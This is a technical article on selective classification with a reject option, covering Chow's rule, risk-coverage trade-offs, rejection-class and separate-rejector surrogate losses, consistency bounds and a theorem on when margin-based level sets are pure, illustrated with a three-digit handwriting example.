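# Selective Classification with a Reject Option: When High-Confidence Regions Contain Only Correct Labels

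## Rejection, margins and what it means for a region to be pure

Selective classification, or classification with a reject option, lets a classifier decline to answer. An ordinary classifier assigns one of K classes to every input, however unclear. A selective classifier can also output "reject", which passes the input to a person or a more expensive procedure. C. K. Chow laid the foundations in a 1957 paper on character-reading machines, and his *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the general relation between a system's error rate and its rejection rate. Interest has since spread to fields such as medical diagnosis, where a classifier can handle the easy cases and leave the hard ones to people, as Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues point out in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025).

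Most work on selective classification tries to lower the error rate among accepted inputs. A stricter goal is to find a region of inputs where the classifier is always correct. A natural way to look for such a region is to accept an input only if its best class outscores the reject option by a fixed margin. Whether this works depends on how good the scores are and on what "correct" means when the labels are partly random.

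### An example with three classes

Suppose a machine sorts scans of three handwritten digits: 1, 4 and 7. A scan does not always settle the matter, because one writer's 1 can look exactly like another writer's 7. The posterior, η_k(x), is the probability that input x has label k. The label with the highest posterior at x is the Bayes label. It is the best possible guess, since any other guess is wrong at least as often. Let all scans fall into four types:

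| Type of scan | Share of inputs | η_1 | η_4 | η_7 | Bayes label | Chance that the Bayes label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.04 |
| B | 30% | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 4 | 0.20 |
| C | 20% | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.45 |
| D | 10% | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 7 | 0.60 |

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, write a selective classifier as a pair (f, g). The classifier f picks a label, and the selection function g gives the probability of accepting x. Coverage is the average of g over all inputs, or the share of inputs accepted. Selective risk is the average loss on the accepted inputs, which is their error rate if a wrong label counts as 1 and a right one as 0.

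A classifier that gives the Bayes label on every scan can reject the worst types first, and its error rate then falls along with its coverage:

| Accepted types | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 100% | 22.6% |
| A, B, C | 90% | 18.4% |
| A, B | 70% | 10.9% |
| A | 40% | 4.0% |

The selective risk in the third row, for instance, is (0.40 × 0.04 + 0.30 × 0.20) / 0.70. The table shows the risk-coverage trade-off, and plotting one column against the other gives a risk-coverage curve. With real data the posteriors are unknown, so we estimate both quantities on a labelled test set. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) estimates coverage as the fraction of examples accepted and selective risk as the error rate among them.

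Selective risk measures errors only on the inputs a classifier accepts. Rejecting types C and D removes 30% of the scans, and the Bayes label would have been right on half of those. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, note more generally that two classifiers can both reach perfect accuracy on the inputs they accept while one rejects many more inputs that it would have classified correctly.

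### Chow's rule

How much to reject depends on what a rejection costs. Let an error cost 1, a correct answer 0 and a rejection c. At an input x, a classifier that outputs label k has an expected cost of 1 − η_k(x), because it errs whenever the true label is something else. The Bayes label makes this cost as small as possible, so the best available answer costs 1 − max_k η_k(x). Rejecting costs c whatever the label turns out to be. Answering is therefore at least as cheap as rejecting exactly when

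1 − max_k η_k(x) ≤ c, or equivalently max_k η_k(x) ≥ 1 − c.

The overall expected cost is the average of these costs over all inputs, so a rule that minimizes the cost at each input also minimizes the overall cost. Chow's rule does this by giving the Bayes label if the top posterior is at least 1 − c and rejecting otherwise. At exact equality, either choice is optimal. With c = 0.25, the threshold in the example is 0.75, so the machine labels types A and B and rejects C and D. Its average cost per scan is 0.016 + 0.060 + 0.075 = 0.151, compared with 0.226 for answering everything and 0.25 for rejecting everything.

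With two classes, the posteriors sum to 1, so the larger one is at least 1/2 and the Bayes label is wrong at most half the time. If c is 1/2 or more, rejecting therefore never has a lower expected loss than guessing. *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss* (Bartlett and Wegkamp, 2008) restricts c to at most 1/2 for this reason. With K classes, the top posterior can be as low as 1/K, so the upper limit on useful values of c rises to 1 − 1/K, which is 2/3 for three digits. On type D, where the best guess is wrong 60% of the time, rejecting at c = 0.55 still has a lower expected loss than guessing. *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection* (Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) still assumes c < 1/2 for any number of classes, because a higher c would allow low-confidence inputs to be accepted. Under this assumption, the Bayes label of every accepted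 input has a posterior above 1/2.

The rule does not require exact posterior probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the two-class case with c = 0.2, where one has to know whether the posterior exceeds 0.8 but not whether it exceeds 0.88 or 0.96.

The rejection cost c can be impossible to set, because the cost of a misdiagnosis and the cost of a specialist's hour may not share a unit. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare Chow's model with two that don't need this cost. One maximizes coverage while keeping selective risk below a target, and the other minimizes selective risk while keeping coverage above a target. They prove that all three lead to the same kind of rule: give the Bayes label and accept the inputs whose error probability is below some threshold. The only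 addition is that the rule may have to choose at random whether to accept an input exactly at the threshold. If the digit machine must keep its selective risk at 10%, it can accept all of type A and a random 80% of type B. Coverage is then 64%, and the selective risk is (0.016 + 0.048) / 0.64 = 10%.

Chow's relation between errors and rejections makes it possible to calculate an error rate without labelled data. If the machine starts by rejecting every scan and slowly raises the error probability it tolerates, it begins accepting type A at 0.04, which lowers the rejection rate by 0.40, and type B at 0.20, which lowers it by another 0.30. Multiplying each drop by the error probability at which it happens and adding the results gives 0.04 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.076, the share of all scans that receive a wrong label. The calculation relies on the posteriors, so if they are wrong, the sum is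 wrong too. Fukunaga and Kessell used the relation to check an assumed model against unlabelled data in a 1972 paper that appears in IEEE Press' *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977).

### Margins, level sets and purity

Ni and colleagues write Chow's rule as the sign of one quantity, max_k η_k(x) − (1 − c). One can read 1 − c as the score of an extra rejection class that competes with the K real ones. This score is constant in Chow's rule, but *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes methods that learn it from data. The margin over rejection is the score of the top real class minus that of the rejection class. With c = 0.25, this margin is 0.21 on type A, 0.05 on B, −0.20 on C and −0.35 on D.

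The runner-up margin is the score of the top real class minus the score of the second real class. On the same four types it is 0.93, 0.65, 0.15 and 0.05. With two classes, both margins rank inputs in the same order, because the second posterior is 1 minus the first. With three or more classes, the rankings can differ. For example, an input with posteriors 0.55, 0.45 and 0 has a runner-up margin of 0.10, while one with posteriors 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 has a runner-up margin of 0.25. The second input has the larger margin, but its best guess is wrong 50% of the time, against 45% for the first. When all errors are equally bad, the top posterior is the better guide. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes that if a network's output probabilities equal the true posteriors, the largest of them is the optimal confidence score.

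The level set L(e) contains all inputs whose margin is at least e, so raising e can remove inputs but never add them. For the margin over rejection at c = 0.25 and true posteriors, L(0) contains types A and B, and L(0.1) contains only type A.

A region is pure for a classifier if the classifier gives the Bayes label at every point in it. The term comes from research on noisy training labels. *Learning with Feature-Dependent Label Noise* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) defines a pure level set for two classes using the distance |η(x) − 1/2|, where η is the posterior of one class. This distance equals the top posterior minus 1/2, so it is both the margin over rejection at c = 1/2 and half the runner-up margin. For more than two classes, *Progressive Purification for Instance-Dependent Partial Label Learning* (2022) and *IRNet* (2022) use the runner-up margin, which is the posterior of the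 correct label minus the highest posterior among the other labels. The other way to generalise the two-class definition is to subtract a rejection score instead.

Whether a region is pure can depend on whether it is defined by true or estimated scores. Suppose a trained model is accurate on types A, B and C but gives type D the scores 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10, so it outputs 4 on type D, where the Bayes label is 7. The level set L(0) defined by true scores still contains only A and B, and it is pure for this model. The level set L(0) defined by estimated scores also contains D, because 0.80 exceeds the threshold of 0.75, so it is not pure. The operator sees only the estimated set. Raising e to 0.1 on the estimated scores removes D, whose estimated margin is 0.05, but it also removes type B, which the model labels correctly, and reduces coverage to 40%. How large e must be depends on the size of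 the scoring error, and a purity theorem gives the exact relation.

### Three senses of "correct"

A region is pure when the classifier agrees with the Bayes label on it, but the Bayes label can be wrong. For example, a classifier that outputs 4 on every scan of type B is pure on that region. Among a hundred such scans, though, about eighty are 4s, fifteen are 7s and five are 1s, so 20% of the observed labels contradict the classifier. Similarly, a classifier that outputs 7 on every scan of type D is pure on that region but wrong 60% of the time. More training cannot remove these errors, because the scans do not contain the information needed to tell the digits apart.

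The second sense of purity is agreement with the observed label, which selective risk measures. A region pure in this sense would need a top posterior of 1 at practically every point, and none of the four types comes close. Chow's rule still limits the error. Bartlett and Wegkamp interpret the rejection cost c as the largest error probability one is willing to tolerate at a given input. If a region contains only inputs with a top posterior of at least 1 − c, and the classifier predicts the most probable label at each of them, at most a share c of its predictions will disagree with the observed labels.

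The third sense is agreement with a noise-free target function, a fixed rule that assigns each x its one true label. El-Yaniv and Wiener assume that some unknown target function determines every label with probability 1, so all posteriors are 0 or 1 and the three senses coincide. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) also measures errors against a ground-truth function, but as a share of all inputs rather than of accepted ones. With the digit machine's figures for types A and B, the selective risk is 10.9%, while the error as a share of all inputs would be 7.6%.

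The senses of purity also differ when labels are recorded wrongly. For example, a fifth type of scan might come only from people writing a 7, while a careless clerk records 60% of these scans as 1. The target label is 7, but the most probable recorded label is 1, so a classifier that learned the recorded labels perfectly would output 1 on every such scan. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep separate posteriors for the clean and corrupted labels, and define purity by the clean posterior. They use "clean label" to mean the Bayes label under that posterior, which can still differ from a particular example's label. In *A Topological Filter for Learning with Label Noise* (2020), purity instead means that the noisy labels of the retained training data match the true ones, and agreement with the Bayes classifier is a separate and easier guarantee.

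### Every point or the average point

A pointwise guarantee covers each accepted input, whereas an average guarantee covers them only as a group and can hold even when the classifier fails completely on some of them.

*Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (2024) gives an example of the average kind. Call a two-class predictor calibrated if, among the inputs to which it gives probability t for class 1, a share t belongs to class 1. If such a predictor rejects whenever its confidence is below 1 − τ, its accuracy on the accepted inputs is at least 1 − τ, because it is right on at least that share of each group of accepted inputs with the same output. Suppose the predictor gives 0.9 to a group in which nine inputs out of ten certainly belong to class 1 and the tenth certainly does not. It is perfectly calibrated and 90% accurate on this group, but an accepted region that contains the group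 is not pure, because the predictor is wrong on every input in the remaining tenth.

Limiting the error rate within each class is stricter than applying the same limit to the total error rate, but it still limits only an average over the class, so errors can be concentrated in some regions. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, study classifiers that may return several plausible labels. In one of their examples, 95% of inputs belong to the first class, and the two classes follow bell curves centred at −1 and 1. A limit on the total error rate then allows almost perfect results on the large class and very poor ones on the small class. They propose limiting the error separately for each class to prevent this, and *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) does the same with a reject option.

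Data alone cannot provide a pointwise guarantee. If inputs vary continuously, a finite sample almost never contains the same x twice, so it cannot rule out that the label probabilities at one particular x differ sharply from those at nearby inputs. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) proves a version of this for methods that return a set of labels. If such a method is to contain the true label with probability 90% at every input and under every possible distribution, its sets must contain on average at least 90% of all labels. For three digits that is 2.7 labels out of 3, which amounts to rejecting nearly every input. Purity has the same problem, because without some restriction on the posteriors, no sample determines the Bayes label at an input it does not contain. A pointwise guarantee therefore requires an assumption, and the main families of methods differ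 in which one they make.

Margin methods aim to match the Bayes label at every accepted point, assuming that the estimated scores are close to the true ones at every input. Methods that accept an input only where all classifiers consistent with the training data agree aim to match the noise-free target label at every accepted point, which El-Yaniv and Wiener call perfect learning. Methods that certify an error rate from held-out labels aim to match the observed label only on average over accepted points. In return, they need little more than Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues' condition that every ordering of the examples is equally probable.

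## Three ways to give rejection a score

Chow's rule gives rejection the fixed score 1 − c and compares it with the true posteriors. In practice, a classifier has to learn its scores from data. Three common designs are to estimate the posteriors and keep the fixed threshold, to add rejection to the classifier as one more output, and to train a separate function that decides whether to answer. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, each design can recover Chow's rule. But a margin of 0.1 means something different in each, and they fail in different ways when the model is too simple.

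### A threshold on an estimated posterior

A neural network computes one raw score for each class. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the softmax score of the observed label. Its average over the random labels at x is smallest when the softmax scores equal the posteriors η_k(x). Ni and colleagues therefore reject x when the largest softmax score is at most 1 − c, and prove that this agrees with Chow's rule if training reaches the lowest possible expected loss.

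Training does not use the cost c, so lowering it from 0.25 to 0.10 only moves the threshold from 0.75 to 0.90. Some older losses contain c, so changing it requires retraining. Other losses put the scores on different scales. With two classes and a single raw score, Ni and colleagues' thresholds for c = 0.25 are log 3 ≈ 1.10 for the logistic loss and 0.5 for the squared loss.

One can also get Chow's rule without estimating posteriors. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* trains K yes/no classifiers, one per class, with unequal penalties for the two kinds of error. With these penalties, "yes" is the best output for class k only if η_k(x) exceeds 1 − c. If c is below 1/2, at most one class can meet this condition, and the system rejects x if none does. The yes/no outputs give no margin because they don't show how far the top posterior lies above the threshold.

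Tests of language models now use the same rule. Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, analyses tests that give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a stated confidence threshold. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If we measure the shortfall from a perfect score and rescale it so that an error counts as 1, we get Chow's costs with c = 1 − t. Jiang proves that, for two labels without noise, allowing abstention doesn't improve the best achievable worst-case loss when t is at most 1/2. For larger t, the gain depends on what the model has to learn. At t = 0.9, abstaining can cut the loss by at most a factor of five.

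### A rejection class as output K+1

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, let a classifier pass an input to a human expert, and they treat this choice as a new class beside the K real ones. The network gets one more output, and it defers when that output has the highest score. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention*, study the version with a fixed rejection cost. Let 1[...] equal 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For a classifier h, the score-based abstention loss is

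L_abs = 1[h(x) ≠ y and h(x) ≠ reject] + c · 1[h(x) = reject].

They rewrite it as

L_abs = 1[h(x) ≠ y] + (1 − c) · 1[h(x) ≠ reject] − (1 − c).

The two forms agree in every case. A correct answer gives 0 + (1 − c) − (1 − c) = 0, a wrong answer gives 1, and a rejection gives 1 + 0 − (1 − c) = c. The last term, −(1 − c), is constant, so it doesn't affect which classifier is best. The other two terms are ordinary error counts, one for the observed label and one, with weight 1 − c, for an imaginary label "reject".

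Error counts are hard to minimise, because a small change in the network usually leaves them unchanged. Training therefore replaces each count with a cross-entropy loss. Let q_k(x) be the softmax score of class k and q_rej(x) that of the rejection output, where the softmax now runs over all K+1 outputs. The surrogate loss is

L = −log q_y(x) − (1 − c) log q_rej(x).

Each training example pushes up two outputs, its label with weight 1 and the rejection output with weight 1 − c. Since the scores must add up to 1, a higher score for one leaves less for the other. Mozannar and Sontag's original loss has the same first term, but it includes the second, with weight 1, only if the expert was right about that example. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) still builds on this loss.

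To find the scores that minimise the surrogate loss, fix an input x and average over its possible labels. This gives

−Σ_k η_k log q_k − (1 − c) log q_rej.

The weights η_k add up to 1, so all the weights together add up to 2 − c. The derivative with respect to the raw score of any output is (2 − c) times the softmax score of that output, minus its weight. The expression is convex in the raw scores, so it reaches its minimum where all these derivatives are zero:

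q_k = η_k / (2 − c) and q_rej = (1 − c) / (2 − c).

Mozannar and Sontag derive the same result for an expert who is right with probability P at x. Their scores are η_k/(1 + P) and P/(1 + P). Setting P = 1 − c gives the formulas above, because deferring to an expert who errs with probability c on every input has the same expected loss as rejecting.

For the three-digit example with c = 0.25, the divisor is 1.75 and the scores are:

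| Type of scan | Top posterior | Top posterior − 0.75 | Score of top class | Score of rejection | Margin between the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.549 | 0.429 | 0.120 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.457 | 0.429 | 0.029 |
| C | 0.55 | −0.20 | 0.314 | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| D | 0.40 | −0.35 | 0.229 | 0.429 | −0.200 |

The signs match Chow's rule, because dividing every score by the same number does not change which is highest. The true rejection score is also the same for every input. The margin over rejection is

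(max_k η_k(x) − (1 − c)) / (2 − c),

so it is at least e exactly when

max_k η_k(x) ≥ 1 − c + e(2 − c).

With c = 0.25, a margin of 0.1 requires a top posterior of at least 0.75 + 0.175 = 0.925. If we subtract 0.75 from the posterior directly, the same margin requires only 0.85.

A posterior cannot exceed 1, so the largest possible true margin is c/(2 − c), which is 0.333 for c = 0.5, 0.143 for c = 0.25 and 0.026 for c = 0.05. If e is larger than this, the level set defined by true scores is empty, but the level set defined by estimated scores may not be. For example, if a trained network gives some class a score of 0.9, the rejection score is at most 0.1 and the estimated margin is at least 0.8. No true margin can be that large at c = 0.25, so we can tell without a label that the scores at this input are wrong, although the predicted class may still be right. A rejection score other than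 0.429 at c = 0.25 is also evidence that the scores are wrong, but scores that look possible can be wrong too.

The formulas also depend on using cross-entropy as the loss. In 2022, Cao and colleagues proposed replacing −log q with (1 − q^0.7)/0.7, a version of the generalised cross-entropy loss. The best scores are then proportional to the weights raised to the power 10/3. On type A, the margin over rejection rises from 0.12 to 0.39, and the largest possible margin at c = 0.25 rises from 0.143 to about 0.45. The decision to accept or reject stays the same, but a cut-off e chosen for one loss is meaningless for the other.

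Adding more outputs changes the scale again. A hospital might let its classifier pass a case to any of several specialists, each with its own output. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, show that the best scores under the cross-entropy loss are then the posteriors and the specialists' accuracies, all divided by 1 plus the sum of those accuracies. If each specialist is right 75% of the time, going from one specialist to two raises the divisor from 1.75 to 2.5 and lowers the largest possible margin from 0.143 to 0.1, even though the scans and the best decision are the same. Montreuil and colleagues prefer to train a softmax over the real classes alone, plus an independent output between 0 and 1 for each specialist. The best scores are then the posteriors and the accuracies themselves, so a margin is a difference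 in the probability of being right.

### A separate rejector

Thresholding a classifier's score works if the score tracks the posterior, but a model from a restricted family, such as linear functions, may be unable to produce such a score. In *Learning with Rejection*, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri therefore train two functions together for problems with the classes + and −. The sign of the predictor h(x) gives the label, and the system accepts x only if the rejector r(x) is positive. If both functions can take any form, the best pair is h = η − 1/2, where η is the posterior of class +, and r = |h| − (1/2 − c). This r is a threshold on the predictor's own confidence, so a separate rejector adds nothing in this case.

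With linear functions, a separate rejector can do much better than a threshold on |h|. Cortes and colleagues give an example in which inputs lie on a line, the best linear predictor is h(x) = x − θ, and the region to reject is everything to the left of some other point. A threshold on |h| can't produce this region because it rejects an interval centred on θ. For illustration, suppose that inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Below 3 the label is a coin flip, from 3 to 6 it is always −, and above 6 it is always +. The best linear predictor is h(x) = x − 6. With c = 0.25, the rejector r(x) = x − 3 rejects exactly the coin flips, for an average loss of 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. Answering everything gives a loss of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Among the inputs below 6, the coin flips have the largest |h|, so they look the most confident. A threshold on |h| reaches them only after it has rejected everything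 between 3 and 9, where the labels are certain, and no positive threshold gives a loss below 0.15.

Training the predictor and rejector together can also improve the predictor. In a toy problem from Mozannar and Sontag, the inputs fall into two groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A linear classifier trained on all the inputs fits neither group. When it is trained with a rejector, it can separate the classes in the smaller group because the rejector sends the larger one to the expert.

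A rejection class can also perform poorly when the allowed functions are restricted. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) turns a predictor and a rejector into a classifier with a rejection class by setting the rejection score to max_k h_k(x) − r(x). The rejector's value is then exactly the highest raw class score minus the raw rejection score. But the new rejection score can be more complicated than either the predictor or the rejector. In the paper's example, inputs fill a ball. A flat plane cuts off a part where the two labels are equally likely, and a second plane separates the two classes in the rest. A linear predictor with a linear rejector solves this perfectly. Linear class scores with a linear rejection score do not, because the rejection score is compared with the higher of the two class scores, so the rejection boundary bends where those scores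 are equal, while the true boundary is flat.

With more than two classes, a loss that trains the classifier and rejector together is harder to find. Ni and colleagues study natural extensions of the two-class losses. For one based on exponentials, recovering Chow's rule requires the ratio of two tuning constants to equal both K − 2 + 2√((K − 1)(1 − c)/c) and 2√((1 − c)/c). These values agree for K = 2, but for three classes and c = 0.25 they are 5.90 and 3.46, so no choice of constants works. The correct rejector depends only on the top posterior, but the one these losses produce also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. Whether a suitable loss existed was an open question until Mao and colleagues constructed several in their predictor-rejector paper.

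A simpler route is to train in two stages. The first trains an ordinary classifier and freezes it, and the second learns only when to reject. The second stage uses a two-class loss that favours rejection on examples the frozen classifier gets wrong and penalises rejection in proportion to c. Mao and colleagues use an exponential loss here. If the frozen classifier errs with probability p at x, the best margin over rejection is ½ log(c/p), which is positive exactly when p is below c and grows without bound as p approaches 0. Because p is this classifier's error probability, the rule still makes sense when its label is not the Bayes label. Soen, Husain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios*, also start from a frozen model. They look for a nearby distribution of inputs on which the model does well, and reject inputs that are much rarer under it than in the real data.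 If the model is Bayes-optimal, one version of this method also gives Chow's rule.

Mao and colleagues compared two-stage training with two versions of the rejection class on photographs of objects in 10 and 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and of house numbers (SVHN). The table shows the average abstention loss over three runs:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, c = 0.05 | CIFAR-100, c = 0.15 | SVHN, c = 0.03 |
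|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection class, cross-entropy | 4.48% | 10.40% | 1.61% |
| Rejection class, generalised cross-entropy | 3.62% | 14.99% | 2.16% |
| Two stages | 3.22% | 9.54% | 0.93% |

Two-stage training is best on all three, and neither version of the rejection class beats the other on all three. But the abstention loss depends on both how often the classifier is right and how well it chooses what to reject. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that when language models learn to abstain during training, most of the apparent advantage over a threshold comes from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain. It cites Feng and colleagues, who made the same observation about classifiers in 2023. The lower losses in the table are therefore weak evidence that a learned rejection score better identifies where the classifier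 is right.

### What consistency bounds guarantee

All these methods minimise a surrogate instead of the abstention loss, so one has to show that minimising the surrogate also minimises the abstention loss. A surrogate is Bayes-consistent if this holds when minimising over all possible functions. Mozannar and Sontag proved Bayes consistency for cross-entropy with a rejection class. Their result concerns the limit, so it doesn't cover a network that is only close to the minimum.

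Mao and colleagues prove a stronger kind of result, a consistency bound. Let the excess of a loss be its average minus the lowest average that the chosen family of models can reach. For the rejection class with cross-entropy, and a family that contains the best possible classifier,

excess abstention loss ≤ √(2(2 − c) × excess surrogate loss).

For c = 0.25 and an excess surrogate loss of 0.0001, the right-hand side is √0.00035, or about 0.019. Cortes and colleagues give a two-class bound without the square root for one of their losses. It multiplies the excess surrogate loss by 1/((1 − c)(1 − 2c)), which is 2.67 at c = 0.25 and grows without limit as c approaches 1/2.

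When the model can represent any scores, the square root in the bound comes from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory. At a given input, the excess abstention loss is (2 − c) times the gap between the highest true score and the true score of the network's output. That output has the highest estimated score, so the gap is at most the sum of the absolute differences between true and estimated scores. Pinsker's inequality limits this sum to √(2D), where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of scores. The excess surrogate loss at this input is exactly (2 − c)D, which gives the bound at a single input. Averaging over all inputs preserves the bound because the average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average.

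Before the averaging step, the argument applies to one input at a time. Training and testing measure only the average surrogate loss, which can be small even when the error in a small region is large. In the digit example with c = 0.25, suppose a network has perfect scores everywhere except on a group of type A scans that makes up 0.5% of all inputs, where it swaps the scores of 1 and 7. Its average surrogate loss is only 0.016 above the minimum, and its average abstention loss is only 0.005 above. But on the affected scans it outputs 7 and is wrong 97% of the time. Its estimated margin there is 0.12, the same as on the type A scans it labels correctly, so no choice of e can remove the bad scans and keep the good ones. If inputs vary continuously, the network could also be wrong at any finite number of points without changing either average.

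For restricted families, the bound has an extra term on each side, the minimizability gap. This is the difference between the lowest average loss that one model in the family can reach and the average of the lowest losses the family can reach at each input separately. The gap is zero if the family contains the best possible classifier and usually positive otherwise. If the surrogate's gap is 0.1 at c = 0.25, the right-hand side is at least √0.35, or about 0.59, even after perfect training, so the bound is of little use. It is also hard to tell whether a surrogate loss is low from its value alone. Even when every label is certain, the cross-entropy loss for the rejection class cannot fall below 1.195 at c = 0.25, because the rejection output always takes part of the score.

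Anqi Mao's thesis, *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, posted in December 2025, brings together bounds of this kind for the rejection class and for separate rejectors, with one-stage and two-stage training. Mozannar and colleagues had shown in 2023 that the rejection class with cross-entropy can miss a perfect classifier even when the model family contains one, and nobody knew of a loss that avoided this and was also Bayes-consistent. The two-stage losses in the thesis do both, which settles a second open question. Mao and colleagues also extend the bounds to finite samples by adding terms that shrink as the training set grows. The left side of each bound is still an average over inputs, so none of these bounds can show that a region is pure.

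## When a margin over rejection makes a region pure

A guarantee for every accepted input needs a limit on the error at every input, but consistency bounds limit only an average. The uniform error, ε, is the largest gap between an estimated score and the true one, over all inputs and all outputs, including the rejection output. If c is at most 1/2 and the estimated margin over rejection is more than 2ε, the classifier gives the Bayes label. Finding ε is a separate, harder problem.

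### The theorem and its proof

Let s_k(x) be the true score of class k at input x, and s_rej(x) the true score of rejection. For a rejection class trained with cross-entropy, the true scores are the minimisers η_k(x)/(2 − c) and (1 − c)/(2 − c), respectively. A hat marks the trained network's estimate, so ŝ_k(x) estimates s_k(x). L(e) and L̂(e) are the level sets under the true and estimated scores, respectively.

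Theorem. Suppose c ≤ 1/2 and every estimated score is within ε of its true value. If the top real class at x beats rejection by more than 2ε in the estimated scores, that class is the Bayes label at x, so L̂(e) is pure for every e > 2ε.

Proof: Let k be the class with the highest estimated score at x. Its true score is at least ŝ_k(x) − ε, and the true rejection score is at most ŝ_rej(x) + ε. Subtracting gives

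s_k(x) − s_rej(x) ≥ ŝ_k(x) − ŝ_rej(x) − 2ε > 0,

so class k truly beats rejection. Both true scores have the divisor 2 − c, so η_k(x) > 1 − c, which is at least 1/2. The other posteriors then add up to less than 1/2, so none of them can reach η_k(x), and k is the Bayes label.

The proof doesn't compare k with the other real classes, and at a given x it uses only the errors at that x. The conclusion therefore holds on any part of the input space where the scores are within ε. But one badly scored group can make the uniform error too large for the theorem to be useful. For the network that swaps the scores of 1 and 7 on a few type A scans, with c = 0.25, the uniform error is 0.549 − 0.017 = 0.53. Twice that is more than 1, and two softmax scores never differ by more than 1, so none of the network's predictions can have the margin the theorem requires.

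The second step of the proof uses only the sign of the true margin. The theorem therefore also holds for other losses that recover Chow's rule, if ε refers to the scores of the loss being used. In two-stage training, for example, a positive true margin means the frozen classifier errs with probability below c, so its label again has a posterior above 1/2.

The factor 2 arises because both the class score and the rejection score can be wrong. With a threshold on an estimated posterior, a margin above ε is enough, because the rejection score 1 − c is exact. A margin above ε is also enough with a rejection class if the operator compares the top class score with the true rejection score instead of the network's own rejection output. The true rejection score is a known constant, equal to 0.7/1.7 = 0.412 at c = 0.3.

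### How often the observed label can still differ

Multiplying the inequality in the proof by 2 − c turns it into a statement about posteriors. At every input in L̂(e), the predicted class k satisfies

η_k(x) ≥ 1 − c + (e − 2ε)(2 − c).

Let c = 0.3, ε = 0.04 and e = 0.10. The margin e exceeds 2ε = 0.08, so the accepted region is pure. The true margin is at least 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02, so the posterior of the predicted class is at least 0.7 + 0.02 × 1.7 = 0.734. Every prediction is the best possible one, but up to 26.6% of the observed labels may still differ from the predictions. Under Chow's rule with perfect scores and no extra margin, up to 30% may differ.

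Suppose the operator wants every accepted input to have a posterior of at least 0.99. This requires (e − 0.08) × 1.7 ≥ 0.29, so the cut-off e must be at least 0.251. But the largest possible true margin at c = 0.3 is 0.3/1.7 = 0.176, so even an input with a completely certain label would fall short of the cut-off if its scores were estimated perfectly. An input could pass only if estimation errors raised its margin by at least 0.075, which is close to the maximum error of 0.08.

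For an input with a certain label and perfectly estimated scores, the formula guarantees a posterior of 1 − 2ε(2 − c), which is 0.864 here. To guarantee 0.99 for such an input, ε must fall from 0.04 to about 0.003. Lowering the rejection cost would still require a small ε. At c = 0.01, a margin of 2ε is enough to guarantee 0.99, but the largest true margin is 0.005, so ε can be at most 0.0025.

Purity alone is much cheaper. The predicted class is the Bayes label as soon as the right-hand side of the formula exceeds 1/2, which happens when

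e > 2ε − (1 − 2c) / (2(2 − c)).

At c = 0.3, the second term is 0.118. With ε = 0.04, the posterior is at least 0.7 − 0.08 × 1.7 = 0.564 even when e = 0, so every input whose top class at least ties with rejection gets its Bayes label. Requiring a margin of more than 2ε also guarantees that Chow's rule, applied to the true posteriors, would accept the input.

At c = 1/2 the second term is zero, and 2ε is the smallest safe cut-off. For example, if two classes have posteriors 0.49 and 0.51, their true scores are 0.327 and 0.340, and the rejection score is 0.333. Errors of 0.04 can raise the first score to 0.367 and lower the rejection score to 0.293. The wrong class then wins with a margin of 0.073 over rejection, so any cut-off up to 0.073 would accept the wrong label. The safe cut-off, 2ε, is only slightly higher at 0.08.

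### Nested level sets and coverage

The theorem would be empty if L̂(e) contained no inputs, so it matters how much the estimated set covers. If every class score moves by at most ε, the highest of them also moves by at most ε. The rejection score moves by at most ε too, so the estimated and true margins differ by at most 2ε at every input. An input with a true margin of at least e + 2ε therefore has an estimated margin of at least e, and an input with an estimated margin of at least e has a true margin of at least e − 2ε. In terms of sets,

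L(e + 2ε) ⊂ L̂(e) ⊂ L(e − 2ε).

This holds for any c and any e. The share of inputs in the left set is a lower bound on the coverage of L̂(e), and the share in the right set is an upper bound.

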